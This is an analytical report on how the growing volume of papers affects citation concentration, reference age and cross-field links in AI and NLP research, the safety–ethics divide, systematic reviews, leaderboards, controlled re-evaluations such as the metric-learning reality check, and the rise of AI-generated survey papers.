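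The table for electrical engineering has a related problem. The bottom half of papers can receive 43.7 per cent of citations only if nearly all the papers counted have about the same number. The count must therefore exclude uncited papers, and most of the papers it includes probably had a single citation that year. If every paper in the bottom half had exactly one, the average was 1.1 citations per paper when the field was small and about 2.5 later. The early average was so close to one that there was hardly any room for inequality, so inequality was almost bound to increase somewhat as citations became more plentiful.

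That does not explain everything, because the top 1 per cent's share kept rising between 50,000 and 100,000 papers while the bottom half's share hardly changed. The stability of citations to the top papers is also hard to dismiss as noise. It is less clear that these patterns mean slower progress. The most cited article in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way of measuring protein in a sample. Biologists cite it to acknowledge a tool, and Chu and Evans agree that one could hardly call the field stagnant.

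### Concentration among authors

The most-cited authors' share of citations can grow even if the most-cited papers' share does not. Suppose ten papers have ten citations each. If one scientist co-wrote all ten, each with a different colleague, that scientist has 100 citations and each colleague has 10.

Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen measured citation inequality among authors in *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021). The University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'* reports that their data covered 4.0 million authors and 26.0 million articles published between 2000 and 2015 in 118 natural and medical disciplines. The share of citations going to the most-cited 1 per cent of authors rose to 21 per cent. Kozlowski and colleagues note that the rise remained after an adjustment for the growth in papers and reference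 lists.

This finding is compatible with the studies that found citations spreading over more papers, since successful scientists now put their names on more joint work. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* lists very large teams and the merging of research fields as possible causes, but says more research is needed to establish the link. A rise in famous authors' share of citations may therefore reflect how scientists organise their work more than what their readers pay attention to.

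### Separating volume from time

Most fields grow every year, so anything else that changes over time will be correlated with their size. Search engines, longer reference lists and the ageing of a field could each make its best-known papers more prominent. Chu and Evans address this in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* by comparing each subject with itself over time and controlling for the calendar year.

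The effect of size remains but becomes much smaller. A tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation of the top-50 list by 0.09, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would add 0.18. The difference in the main results is 0.49, and most of it seems to reflect the passage of time or lasting differences between subjects.

The passage of 15 years has the same estimated effect as a tenfold increase in a field's size. In a field that doubles every 15 years, size would add less than 0.03 over that period and time would add 0.09. In a field that doubles every two years, as NeurIPS submissions did between 2016 and 2020, a tenfold increase takes under seven years, and size would add about twice as much as time. If the estimate applies outside the subjects it came from, size matters most in the fastest-growing fields.

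Chu and Evans also looked for changes in the citation habits of individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1 per cent. The size of the field when the author first published mattered far less. The trend is therefore unlikely to come only from new generations with different training. But an author's habits could also have changed over time for reasons unrelated to the number of papers, and Chu and Evans accept that they cannot rule this out with their data.

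No direct replication of their study seems to have appeared. The closest is *The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 16 disciplines from 1980 to 2019 with mostly different data. It also found rising inequality and increasingly stable top-50 lists, to which the same objection about chance applies. The papers that together receive 80 per cent of a year's citations became a smaller share of the literature, and in nearly all disciplines they were almost five years older on average by 2019. But fewer new papers went uncited in their first two years, as in Varga's results.

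The disciplines that grew fastest also had the largest rises in inequality. With only 16 disciplines, some other difference between them could easily explain this. Houssard and colleagues wrote that the effect of growth can't be isolated in real data, so they ran a simulation in which only the growth rate varied.

In the simulation, a growing number of papers appear each year, and each cites ten others. Four times out of five, the cited paper already has citations and is chosen with probability proportional to its citation count. Otherwise it is an uncited paper from the last two years, chosen at random. Papers still uncited after two years drop out. The researchers ran the model 100 times for each growth rate, stopping each run when it contained 50,000 papers.

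At the same total size, faster growth led to more citation inequality and more stable rankings. When many papers arrive at once, each gets too few early citations to catch up with the established ones. Crowding can therefore keep old papers highly ranked even if readers don't become lazier or more conservative.

This shows that growth could be sufficient, but not how much it contributes in practice, as Houssard and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, all papers are equally good and there are no topics, so everyone chooses from the same literature. Real researchers mostly compete for attention within a speciality, and a field that grows by adding specialities might not crowd anyone out. Houssard and colleagues also tested the effect of how fast a literature grows, whereas Chu and Evans studied the effect of how large it is. A large field that has stopped growing should be a problem on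 Chu and Evans's account, but much less of one in the simulation.

Another approach is to shuffle the real network. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) swapped the targets of randomly chosen pairs of citations while roughly preserving how many citations papers made and received within each year and each journal or subject. Any trend that survives the shuffling could be a by-product of more papers and longer reference lists. The study examined a shift in how papers build on earlier work, and the comparison indicated that growth alone could not explain it.

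This kind of shuffling would need some changes before it could test the results on concentration, because it keeps citation counts, and therefore the Gini coefficient, nearly the same. It also could not show whether growth had changed researchers' behaviour. If researchers cite more classics because they feel overwhelmed, the trend is real and volume caused it, but shuffling could not identify that cause.

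A convincing test would need the number of papers to rise suddenly in some fields but not others, for reasons unrelated to how their researchers choose references. The recent surge in submissions is sudden enough, and it reached some subjects before others. But the language models that probably caused much of it also help authors find and select references, so comparing these subjects would not separate the effect of more papers from the effect of a new way of citing them.

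## Citation patterns inside AI research

AI papers cite younger work than they did a decade ago, and papers on language processing send a smaller share of their citations to other disciplines. Growth in the number of papers would by itself produce much of this pattern. The changes could also mean that researchers are losing touch with older work and neighbouring fields, but most of the studies do not adequately correct for growth. Researchers in AI safety also work largely separately from those in AI ethics, though there is little evidence that growth caused this separation.

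### Links to other fields

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces citations between AI and other fields from 1950 onwards, using the Microsoft Academic Graph database. Early AI papers drew strongly on philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. AI also relies less on psychology and cognitive science than it used to, according to a summary by co-author Rahwan.

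Frank and colleagues found that other fields, including the social sciences, do not cite AI research in proportion to its growing output. Frank also wrote in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that company laboratories have overtaken universities as the hubs of AI research, and that social scientists are less likely to cite papers from companies.

Comparing citations with output accounts for AI's size, but it means that other fields keep up only if their citations grow as fast as AI's output. If AI researchers published ten times as many papers and sociologists cited twice as many of them, sociologists would be using more AI research, but the share they cite would fall by a factor of five. The finding means that outsiders cite a shrinking share of AI research. This is expected when people have limited reading time, and it does not show that they have lost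 interest.

In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) studied citations in one part of AI, natural language processing (NLP). They collected 76,745 papers published between 1965 and 2022 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. These papers contained 3.1 million citations. The researchers used a classifier that was 86 per cent accurate to sort the cited papers into 23 fields.

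| Citations made by NLP papers | Earlier share | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| To other NLP papers | 5% (1980) | 40% |
| To computer science | 54% (1990) | 83% |
| To linguistics, out of all citations outside computer science | 60% (2000) | 27% |

They also calculated a diversity index, 1 minus the sum of the squares of each field's share of citations. It is 0 if all citations go to one field and approaches 1 if they are spread evenly over many. For citations that NLP papers make, the index fell by 0.18, or about 30 per cent, between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08. The abstract reports a larger fall, from 0.58 to 0.31, but in the main text 0.31 is the figure for citations that NLP papers receive.

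The size of the fall is uncertain, because the index does not match the shares in the table. If 83 per cent of citations go to one field, the index cannot be higher than 1 − 0.83², or 0.31, but a drop of 0.18 that amounts to 30 per cent would leave it at about 0.42. NLP's citations have become less diverse by both measures, though.

### Isolation or more papers to cite

Wahle and colleagues acknowledged that NLP's growth may have driven some of these trends. They did not adjust for the general rise in publications and did not expect that doing so would change their conclusions, but a rough calculation suggests it could.

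Let *N* be the number of NLP papers available to cite and *R* the number of relevant papers from elsewhere. Suppose NLP authors are always *w* times as likely to cite an NLP paper as one of the others. The share *s* of their citations that stays within NLP then satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *wN*/*R*.

A rise in *s* from 5 to 40 per cent multiplies the left side by 12.7. With *w* unchanged, the NLP literature would have had to grow 12.7 times as much as the rest between 1980 and 2020. If the rest grew fivefold, at the long-run rate for science of 4.1 per cent a year, NLP would have had to grow about 63-fold, doubling every 6.7 years.

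NLP could plausibly have grown at that rate, since submissions to the main ACL conference, one of the field's leading meetings, doubled roughly every four years between 2013 and 2022. Growth could therefore explain the whole rise in self-citation without any loss of interest in other fields. This calculation assumes that the number of other relevant papers grew no faster than science as a whole.

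In 2022, NLP's share of self-citations matched the average for the 23 fields. NLP papers in 1980 may have cited other fields partly because NLP was young and had little work of its own to cite.

Growth is a weaker explanation for the decline of linguistics. Linguistics' share is measured only against other fields outside computer science, so the number of NLP papers cancels out. Those other fields would have had to grow about four times as much as linguistics in 20 years to produce the decline. A change of method is a more likely cause. Wahle and colleagues found that mathematics had taken over much of linguistics' share, probably because NLP had adopted deep learning, which trains large neural networks and depends heavily on mathematics.

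### Younger reference lists

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined the references of 71,568 papers in the ACL Anthology. In papers from 2014, about 30 per cent of references were at least ten years old, the highest share on record. By 2021 the share had fallen to 17.5 per cent, the lowest on record.

They called the neglect of good, relevant older work "citational amnesia", but noted that only an expert can judge which old papers deserved a citation. The drop is also smaller in absolute terms than it looks, because reference lists grew by 42 per cent between 2014 and 2021. For every 100 references in a 2014 paper, of which about 30 were old, a 2021 paper had about 142, of which about 25 were old.

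Papers on some topics cite much newer work than papers on others. Singh and colleagues found that papers with "word alignment" or "Penn Treebank" in the title, both associated with older methods, had some of the oldest references, while those with "language models" or "social media" in the title had some of the youngest. As researchers move to newer topics, the average age of the field's references falls even if citation habits within each topic stay the same.

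### How growth lowers the average age

Growth has a similar effect even within one topic. Suppose authors cite only papers from the previous three years and choose among them at random.

| | Papers from three years ago | Two years ago | Last year | Average age of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.0 years |
| Output doubles every year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1.6 years |

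In both rows, authors are equally likely to cite any available paper. The average is lower in the second row only because more of the available papers are recent.

Real authors lose interest in papers gradually. Suppose the chance of citing a paper of age *a* falls in proportion to e^(−*da*), where *d* is the rate at which interest fades. If the literature grows steadily at rate *g* (the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor), the number of papers of age *a* is proportional to e^(−*ga*). Multiplying the two gives the age distribution of references, which is proportional to e^(−(*d* + *g*)*a*) and has an average of

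1/(*d* + *g*).

With *d* = 0.06, the average reference is about 10 years old in a literature growing 4 per cent a year, 5 years old at 15 per cent, and 2.5 years old at 40 per cent.

According to this formula, steady growth keeps the average age of references low and constant. The average falls only when growth speeds up or interest in papers fades faster. It takes years to settle after a change, because papers from the slower period remain available to cite.

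### Do the studies allow for growth?

Singh and colleagues did not correct for growth, although they listed the "explosion of paper count" as a likely cause, alongside deep learning.

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared fields that grew at different speeds. It calculated the average age of the references in about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022 in 15 categories. The table shows eight of the categories.

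| arXiv category | Papers in 2013 | Papers in 2022 | Growth | Average age in 2013 (years) | Average age in 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing (cs.CL) | 219 | 7,133 | 33-fold | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision (cs.CV) | 662 | 14,625 | 22-fold | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 696 | 13,754 | 20-fold | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Security (cs.CR) | 460 | 2,843 | 6-fold | 9.7 | 7.6 |
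| Algorithms (cs.DS) | 704 | 1,237 | 1.8-fold | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 1,383 | 2,114 | 1.5-fold | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Information theory (cs.IT) | 1,963 | 2,541 | 1.3-fold | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Particle physics (hep-ph) | 4,642 | 5,174 | 1.1-fold | 10.3 | 13.7 |

With one exception, references became much younger in the fastest-growing categories and slightly or considerably older in those that hardly grew. Security, which is not an AI category, grew at an intermediate rate, and the age of its references fell by an intermediate amount. This supports growth as an explanation and counts against the idea that NLP researchers are unusually prone to forget older work.

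The exception is cs.AI, where the average age of references fell by ten years although the category grew only 1.5-fold. The 2013 figure looks odd, possibly because authors uploaded a batch of old papers that year. In 2014 the number of papers halved and the average age dropped to 12.2 years. Even measured from 2014, the fall is large for a category of this size. Authors in cs.AI also cite neighbouring categories, so the growth of those categories probably matters more than the growth of cs.AI itself.

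Nguyen and Eger argued that younger references are a natural result of fast growth, but did not calculate how large the effect should be. The formula above gives a rough estimate. For the average age of references in language processing to fall from 10.9 to 6.15 years, *d* + *g* must rise by 0.07. An increase in annual growth from 5 to 13 per cent would eventually be enough. Submissions to the ACL conference grew by about 20 per cent a year over the period, so growth could account for the entire fall if the field had previously grown much more slowly.

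The average age of references in language processing, vision and machine learning has barely changed since 2020. Nguyen and Eger took this as a sign that the decline might soon stop. But growth in these categories had slowed, which, according to the formula, could also explain why the averages levelled off. If so, the surge in papers since 2024 should already be making reference lists younger again.

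Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, argued instead that growth in publication does not directly drive the decline in citations to older work, because a decline remained after they adjusted for the number of papers. They sampled papers in 20 fields, and separately in NLP and machine learning, from a database of about 240 million papers, covering 1980 to 2023. The share of references more than ten years old had fallen from its peak by 12.8 per cent in NLP, by 5.5 per cent in machine learning, and by an average of 2.2 per cent in the 20 fields.

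Their adjustment cannot support that conclusion. It divides the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, the logarithm rises by a third, so the adjusted age falls by a quarter even if the real age stays the same. A correction for growth should instead raise the figure for a growing field, to offset the larger share of recent papers available to cite.

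The adjustment also uses the number of papers a field publishes, whereas the formula depends on how fast that number is growing. The same problem affects the correlations Wahle and colleagues calculated between reference age and the number of papers. In NLP, the correlation was 0.65 for 2000–2010 and −0.47 for 2010–2020. The sign could reverse this way if growth was steady in the first decade and sped up in the second, so the reversal does not rule out growth as an explanation.

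Researchers' habits may also have changed, since deep learning made many older methods obsolete in the same years that publication accelerated. In the formula, a faster loss of interest (*d*) has exactly the same effect as faster growth (*g*), so we can't distinguish them from the average age alone. Counting how often new papers cite each paper of a given age would separate the two. If a typical ten-year-old paper is as likely as before to appear in a new reference list of the same length, researchers are not losing interest in older work any faster than they used to.

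### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety researchers try to keep highly capable systems under control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject.

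The researchers' network links people who have written papers together and does not include citations. It covers the 4,564 authors with at least two of the selected papers. Based on keywords in those papers, the researchers classified 27 per cent of the authors as purely safety, 22 per cent as purely ethics and 51 per cent as mixed. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1 per cent joined two people in the same class. If links formed at random and everyone had the same number, the figure would be about 38 per cent.

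The method causes some of this separation. An author counts as purely safety only if all the keywords in their papers come from the safety list. Two co-authors share at least one paper, so if a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write together, at least one of them must be classed as "mixed". Roytburg and Miller compared the result with randomly shuffled labels, but this does not remove the effect, because shuffling breaks the connection between authors' labels and their shared papers.

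The network also seems to depend on a few well-connected people. The top 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the analysis ranks authors.) The figure was still 86.4 per cent after the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Nearly all of the dependence therefore comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

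Distances between authors suggest a real but modest gap between safety and ethics research. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics are connected at that distance, so ethics researchers are at least as far from one another as from safety researchers. Within seven steps, the difference between same-group and cross-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

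### Whether volume caused the divide

Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into one network, which can show that AI safety and AI ethics are separate, but not whether they grew apart as the number of papers increased. The history of the two fields suggests they may have been separate from the start. AI safety developed partly from philosophers' arguments about threats to human survival, and AI ethics from critical theory and studies of technology in society.

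Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also describe a difference in outlook between ethics researchers, who have long worked on injustice and tangible harms, and safety researchers, who have mainly tried to anticipate risks from future AI capabilities. A disagreement about which problems matter most could keep the groups apart even if both had time to read everything.

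Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how the safety and ethics fields treat racial harm. Over that period, the annual number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Silva and Oduro define safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, who include work on robustness and explainability.

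The share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people or social groups, which ethics researchers study, was 10.6 per cent in 2020–2022 and 11.3 per cent in 2023–2025. If the growing number of papers were pushing safety and ethics researchers apart, this share should have fallen, though it was already low and had little room to do so.

Ethics and safety researchers increasingly publish at the same conferences. The share of ethics papers published at three specialist ethics conferences fell from 40 per cent in 2020–2022 to 32 per cent in 2023–2025, as more of the work appeared at general conferences, where safety researchers publish almost everything. Silva and Oduro's figures do not show whether the two groups cite each other, and publishing at the same conference does not guarantee that they do, especially when it accepts several thousand papers.

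### Testing fragmentation at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

None of these studies tracks how fragmentation or citation inequality at the three big conferences has changed with the number of papers, so they do not test the claim that growth is splitting machine learning's citation network. The work on NLP comes closest, but it measures citations to other disciplines and to older papers, and a field could cite both less often while its own topics stayed closely connected.

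The data for a direct test exist, at least for ICLR. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* used a public dataset of ICLR submissions and citation records from the search service Semantic Scholar. Researchers could sort papers into topics using their abstracts rather than their citations, then compare the number of citations between topics each year with the number expected from the topics' sizes. To measure inequality in citations, they could track each year's papers for the same length of time and include those that nobody cited.

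The years from 2016 to 2020 would be especially useful for testing whether volume causes fragmentation, because NeurIPS submissions almost quadrupled and authors did not yet have ChatGPT to find references. Deep learning was also changing what researchers cited in those years, but some topics grew much faster than others, so they can be compared. If volume does cause fragmentation, citations between the fastest-growing topics and the rest of the field should have fallen the most, relative to the topics' size.

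## How the field synthesises its results, and what volume does to it

Researchers who cannot read most papers can still learn what those papers found if somebody combines the results. Medicine has formal rules for doing this, but by 2010 systematic reviews included only a minority of clinical trials, while some questions had reviews from several teams. Machine learning has no comparable system and relies mainly on survey papers and leaderboards, which seldom check the results they collect. A few teams have rerun many published methods under the same conditions. This gives more trustworthy answers but is too expensive to cover more than a small part of the literature.

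### Systematic reviews in medicine

A systematic review finds, selects and assesses studies by rules that its authors fix in advance. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* lists the usual steps:

1. The team searches bibliographic databases and removes duplicates.
2. It screens titles and abstracts, obtains the full text of anything that might qualify, and screens again.
3. It groups reports of the same study, so that a trial described in three articles counts once.
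4. It extracts the data from each study.
5. It synthesises the data and writes the report.

If the studies measured the same thing, the synthesis can include a meta-analysis, which combines their results into one estimate. In the simplest version, study *i* contributes an estimate *y*ᵢ with variance *v*ᵢ, and the pooled estimate is

Σ(*y*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*v*ᵢ).

Pooling weights each study by the inverse of its variance, so precise studies count for more. Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, with a standard error of 1, and another finds 6 points, with a standard error of 2. The variances are 1 and 4, so the first trial gets four times the weight. The pooled estimate is 2.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9. This method assumes that both trials measured the same underlying effect, which is reasonable only if their patients, doses and measurements were similar.

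Systematic reviews take more than a year on average. Borah and colleagues (2017) examined 195 of them, which took an average of 67 weeks to write and publish, according to *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* found that teams reviewing animal studies underestimated the time they would need. They planned for a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5 to submit the review and 16.2 to publish it. Reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health care research largely with volunteers, took a median of 2.4 years from protocol to publication.

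### How soon a review goes out of date

New studies keep appearing while a team writes its review. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median gap of eight months between the last search and publication in 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011. *PROTOCOL: Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews* reports that Shojania and colleagues (2007) found signs that 7 per cent of reviews were out of date when published. In subjects with high publication rates, reviews stay current for a median of just under three years, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*.

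Updating a review can take as much effort as writing it. When researchers repeated the search for a review of neuropathic pain in animals three years later, they had 11,000 new publications to screen. A "living" review avoids such a backlog because the team repeats the search at short intervals and adds new studies as they appear. In this example, the team would have screened about 300 publications a month. But the total screening stays the same unless software does some of it, and the team has to keep screening for as long as the review is supposed to be current.

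An out-of-date review is often still right. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010 and found that 43 per cent had an update by June 2017. Of the 204 updates that included a meta-analysis of the main outcome, only 8 changed the review's conclusion, and more than half added no new trials to that analysis. The pattern may be different for the reviews that nobody updated, and conclusions about a medical treatment probably change less often than conclusions about a machine-learning method.

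### Missing and redundant reviews

*Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day* (Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers, 2010) estimated that medicine was publishing 75 trials a day, or about 27,000 a year, up from perhaps 14 a day in 1979. The yearly total is slightly lower than the number of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026.

Only a minority of those trials had been through a systematic review, and Cochrane could not keep even half of its reviews up to date. Yet 11 reviews a day would have been roughly enough to cover the 75 new trials if no two reviews had covered the same ones. Bastian and colleagues cite estimates that a typical review contains between 6 and 16 trials, so 11 reviews could include between 66 and 176. In practice many reviews overlapped heavily, though some overlap is useful because a second team can catch errors or update an old review. Reviewers also had a backlog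 of older trials to get through.

Since 2010, the number of reviews has grown much faster than the medical literature as a whole. *Epistemonikos*, which describes a database of reviews, estimates that 104 appeared each day by 2020, more than nine times the 2010 figure. Yearly additions to MEDLINE rose by only about a third over the same period. The two estimates may define reviews differently, so the true increase could be smaller. *Redundant trials can be prevented* cites complaints that many reviews are redundant, misleading or in conflict with each other, which leaves doctors to work out which to believe.

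Rising standards have slowed the work too. Early Cochrane reviews were 10 or 20 pages long, but a health technology agency's review can now be several hundred, often longer than the reports of all the trials it covers combined. Bastian and colleagues thought medicine might have to choose between elaborate reviews of a quarter of its questions and simpler reviews of most of them.

### Four ways of combining machine-learning results

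Machine learning has mostly done without elaborate reviews. Its researchers combine results in four main ways.

| | What it combines | What it leaves out | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey paper | Ideas and findings from dozens or hundreds of papers | Usually, any check of the results | Any team that picks a topic |
| Leaderboard | Scores on one task and dataset | Cost, tuning, failed attempts and the reasons a method works | Authors who report scores, and whoever maintains the site |
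| Controlled re-evaluation | New runs of published methods under the same conditions | Methods that are too expensive to run, and other conditions | One team with enough computing power |
| Meta-analysis | Published estimates of the same effect | Unpublished results | One team, without new experiments |

Surveys cover the most papers but inherit any errors in them. A re-evaluation can find those errors, but only in the methods that its team has the time and computing power to run.

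### Leaderboards and Papers with Code

A benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset and a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks methods by their scores on it. For years, Papers with Code was the main collection of leaderboards. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), each leaderboard covered one combination of task, dataset and metric, and the site linked papers to their code. Readers could see at once which method had the top score and try to run it.

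Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed it in July 2025. According to CodeSOTA, which runs a competing site, the old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An archive of the data survives, but nobody updates it. In June 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face described an attempt to revive the service using AI agents to extract results from papers and build leaderboards. Rogge was the only person checking the results at that point, so how fast the new site grows could depend on how many results one person can verify.

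Even a well-maintained leaderboard exaggerates progress as it gets longer. If every method on it had a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and each reported score included a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected top score would be 80 with one method, about 81.5 with 10, about 82.5 with 100 and about 83.2 with 1,000. The top score would rise steadily although no method was more accurate than the others. Real methods share a test set, so their errors are partly the same and the effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of papers. Testing the leading methods again on new data would remove it.

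### A re-evaluation of metric learning

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested whether the progress in metric learning was real. Metric learning trains a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same thing get similar lists. Image search and face recognition use it.

Researchers in this subfield mostly compete to design a better loss function, the formula that training tries to make as small as possible. The triplet loss, one of the two classic ones, takes an image (the anchor), another image of the same class and one of a different class. If *d*₊ is the distance from the anchor to the image of the same class and *d*₋ the distance to the other, the loss is

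max(0, *d*₊ − *d*₋ + *m*).

The triplet loss falls to zero once the image of the other class is farther away than the image of the same class by at least the margin *m*. The contrastive loss, the other classic, penalises pairs of images from the same class for being too far apart and pairs from different classes for being too close.

Many papers reported that their new loss more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues found several reasons for doubt:

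- **Different networks.** The networks had already learned from a large image collection before metric learning began. On a dataset of birds, one called GoogleNet started at 41.1 per cent accuracy and another, ResNet50, at 48.7. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 for its own method and compared it with methods that had used GoogleNet.
- **Undisclosed details.** The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which its authors said was worth 2 points on the birds. The paper did not mention it.
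- **Tuning on the test set.** Most researchers checked accuracy on the test images during training and reported the best figure. This rewards settings that happen to suit those images.
- **Weak baselines.** Some of the low scores for the classic losses seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only a few of the available comparisons. A batch of 32 images contains 496 pairs, for example, and this code would have used 16. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the classic losses again.

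To remove these differences, Musgrave and colleagues ran 14 methods with the same network, batch size and image processing. They searched for good settings for each method in 50 rounds, using only the training classes, then repeated the final training ten times. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour was in the same class.

| | Birds | Cars | Online products |
|---|---|---|---|
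| Before metric learning | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Best of 12 methods from 2016–2019 | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| Worst of 12 methods from 2016–2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 71.0 |

No newer method beat the contrastive loss on the bird dataset. The best newer methods beat it by 3.7 points on the car dataset and 3.1 on the product dataset, relative gains of between 4 and 5 per cent. These gains are larger than the margins of error, so the subfield had made some progress. On a stricter measure based on more than the nearest neighbour, the best result for cars was 13 per cent better than the contrastive loss, still far short of doubling it.

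The top scores for cars and products in the table both came from losses designed for face recognition. Metric-learning papers had consistently left these losses out of their comparisons, although nothing about them is specific to faces. Metric-learning researchers had therefore spent years competing with each other while face-recognition researchers had methods at least as good.

Equal conditions are not necessarily fair to every method. One newer loss did poorly with batches of 32 images, but with batches of 256 it did about as well as the others on the bird images. A different network might also have changed the ranking. The results show how the methods compare in one reasonable setup, which is still much more than the original papers could show.

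Such projects are rare because they require so much computation. Each round of the search trained four networks, so 14 methods on three datasets needed up to 8,400 training runs, plus about 1,700 for the final results. Each new method adds several hundred more, and new methods keep appearing while the experiments run.

### Re-evaluations since 2025

More recently, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' scores on mathematics problems depended heavily on details such as the random seed, the wording of the prompt and even the hardware. Under standard conditions, methods based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improved the models much less than their papers had reported.

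Small tests are part of the problem. AIME 2024, a mathematics exam that many of these papers used, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model had an even chance of getting each question right, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a 5-point improvement on a single run would be weak evidence of a better model.

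AI agents may reduce the work that checks like these take. In 2026 Hugging Face ran a challenge to reproduce ICML papers claim by claim with AI agents, and by 17 July it had given out all 750 grants of computing time. Reproducing one paper can show whether its experiments give the reported numbers, but not whether its method beats its rivals under equal conditions, since an agent could faithfully reproduce an unfair comparison.

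### Why published results are hard to pool

A meta-analysis would take much less work than rerunning every experiment, but it weights each result by its variance, which machine-learning papers rarely provide. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric-learning papers reported no confidence intervals. Without them, an analyst would have to guess the weights or give a single lucky run the same weight as an average of ten runs.

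The gains reported in different papers also measure different things. A 5-point gain may come from the new method, but also from more training data, a larger network or more tuning. Suppose researchers try 50 settings for their own method and report the best, but try only one for the baseline. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the new method will lead by about 2.2 points on average even if the two are equally good. An analyst could correct for this if papers stated the number of settings tried for each method.

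More papers do not help if they share an error. Write each paper's reported gain as

true gain + shared bias + the paper's own random error.

Averaging *n* papers divides the standard deviation of the random error by √*n* but does not reduce any bias they share. Suppose 100 papers copy the same baseline score, which is 20 points too low, and each also has a random error of 3 points. Their average gain over the baseline will have a random error of only 0.3 points but will still be 20 points too high. More papers would make the average look even more precise without correcting the bias.

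In metric learning, Musgrave and colleagues averaged the improvements over the contrastive loss that 11 papers had reported, and the average was far larger than the improvement they measured themselves.

Researchers also seldom publish failed experiments, so a review of the literature misses most of them. Medicine partly solves this with registers that record trials when they start, which lets a reviewer look for trials that never led to a paper. Researchers registered about 30 trials a week until leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered ones. The number then rose to more than 200. Machine learning has nothing comparable, and a register would be harder to run there because a team may try hundreds of small variations in a week.

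### More surveys on the same topics

Most surveys avoid these statistical problems because they don't calculate a combined result. They sort papers into groups, explain how the methods relate and point out open questions, which is often what a newcomer needs most. But a survey that took its numbers from metric-learning papers in 2019 would have described years of rapid progress.

Good explanations take a lot of work and usually bring less credit than new methods. *Distill*, an online journal launched in 2017, published carefully edited interactive articles about machine learning, many of which explained existing ideas. Its editors paused it in 2021, citing burnout among the volunteers who ran it.

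Ordinary surveys have meanwhile become much more common. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, found 10,063 computer-science papers on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in the title. (A DDoS attack overwhelms a website with requests from many computers.) The number rose every year, and faster from about 2022. A title search will also catch some papers that aren't surveys, such as those on code review, but that should not affect the trend much.

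Three AI detectors indicated that the share of machine-written text in these surveys rose faster after 2022. Lin and colleagues also counted people who submitted more than three surveys in a month with at most one collaborator, and found more of them each year. Some of these people had published little or nothing on the subjects they surveyed.

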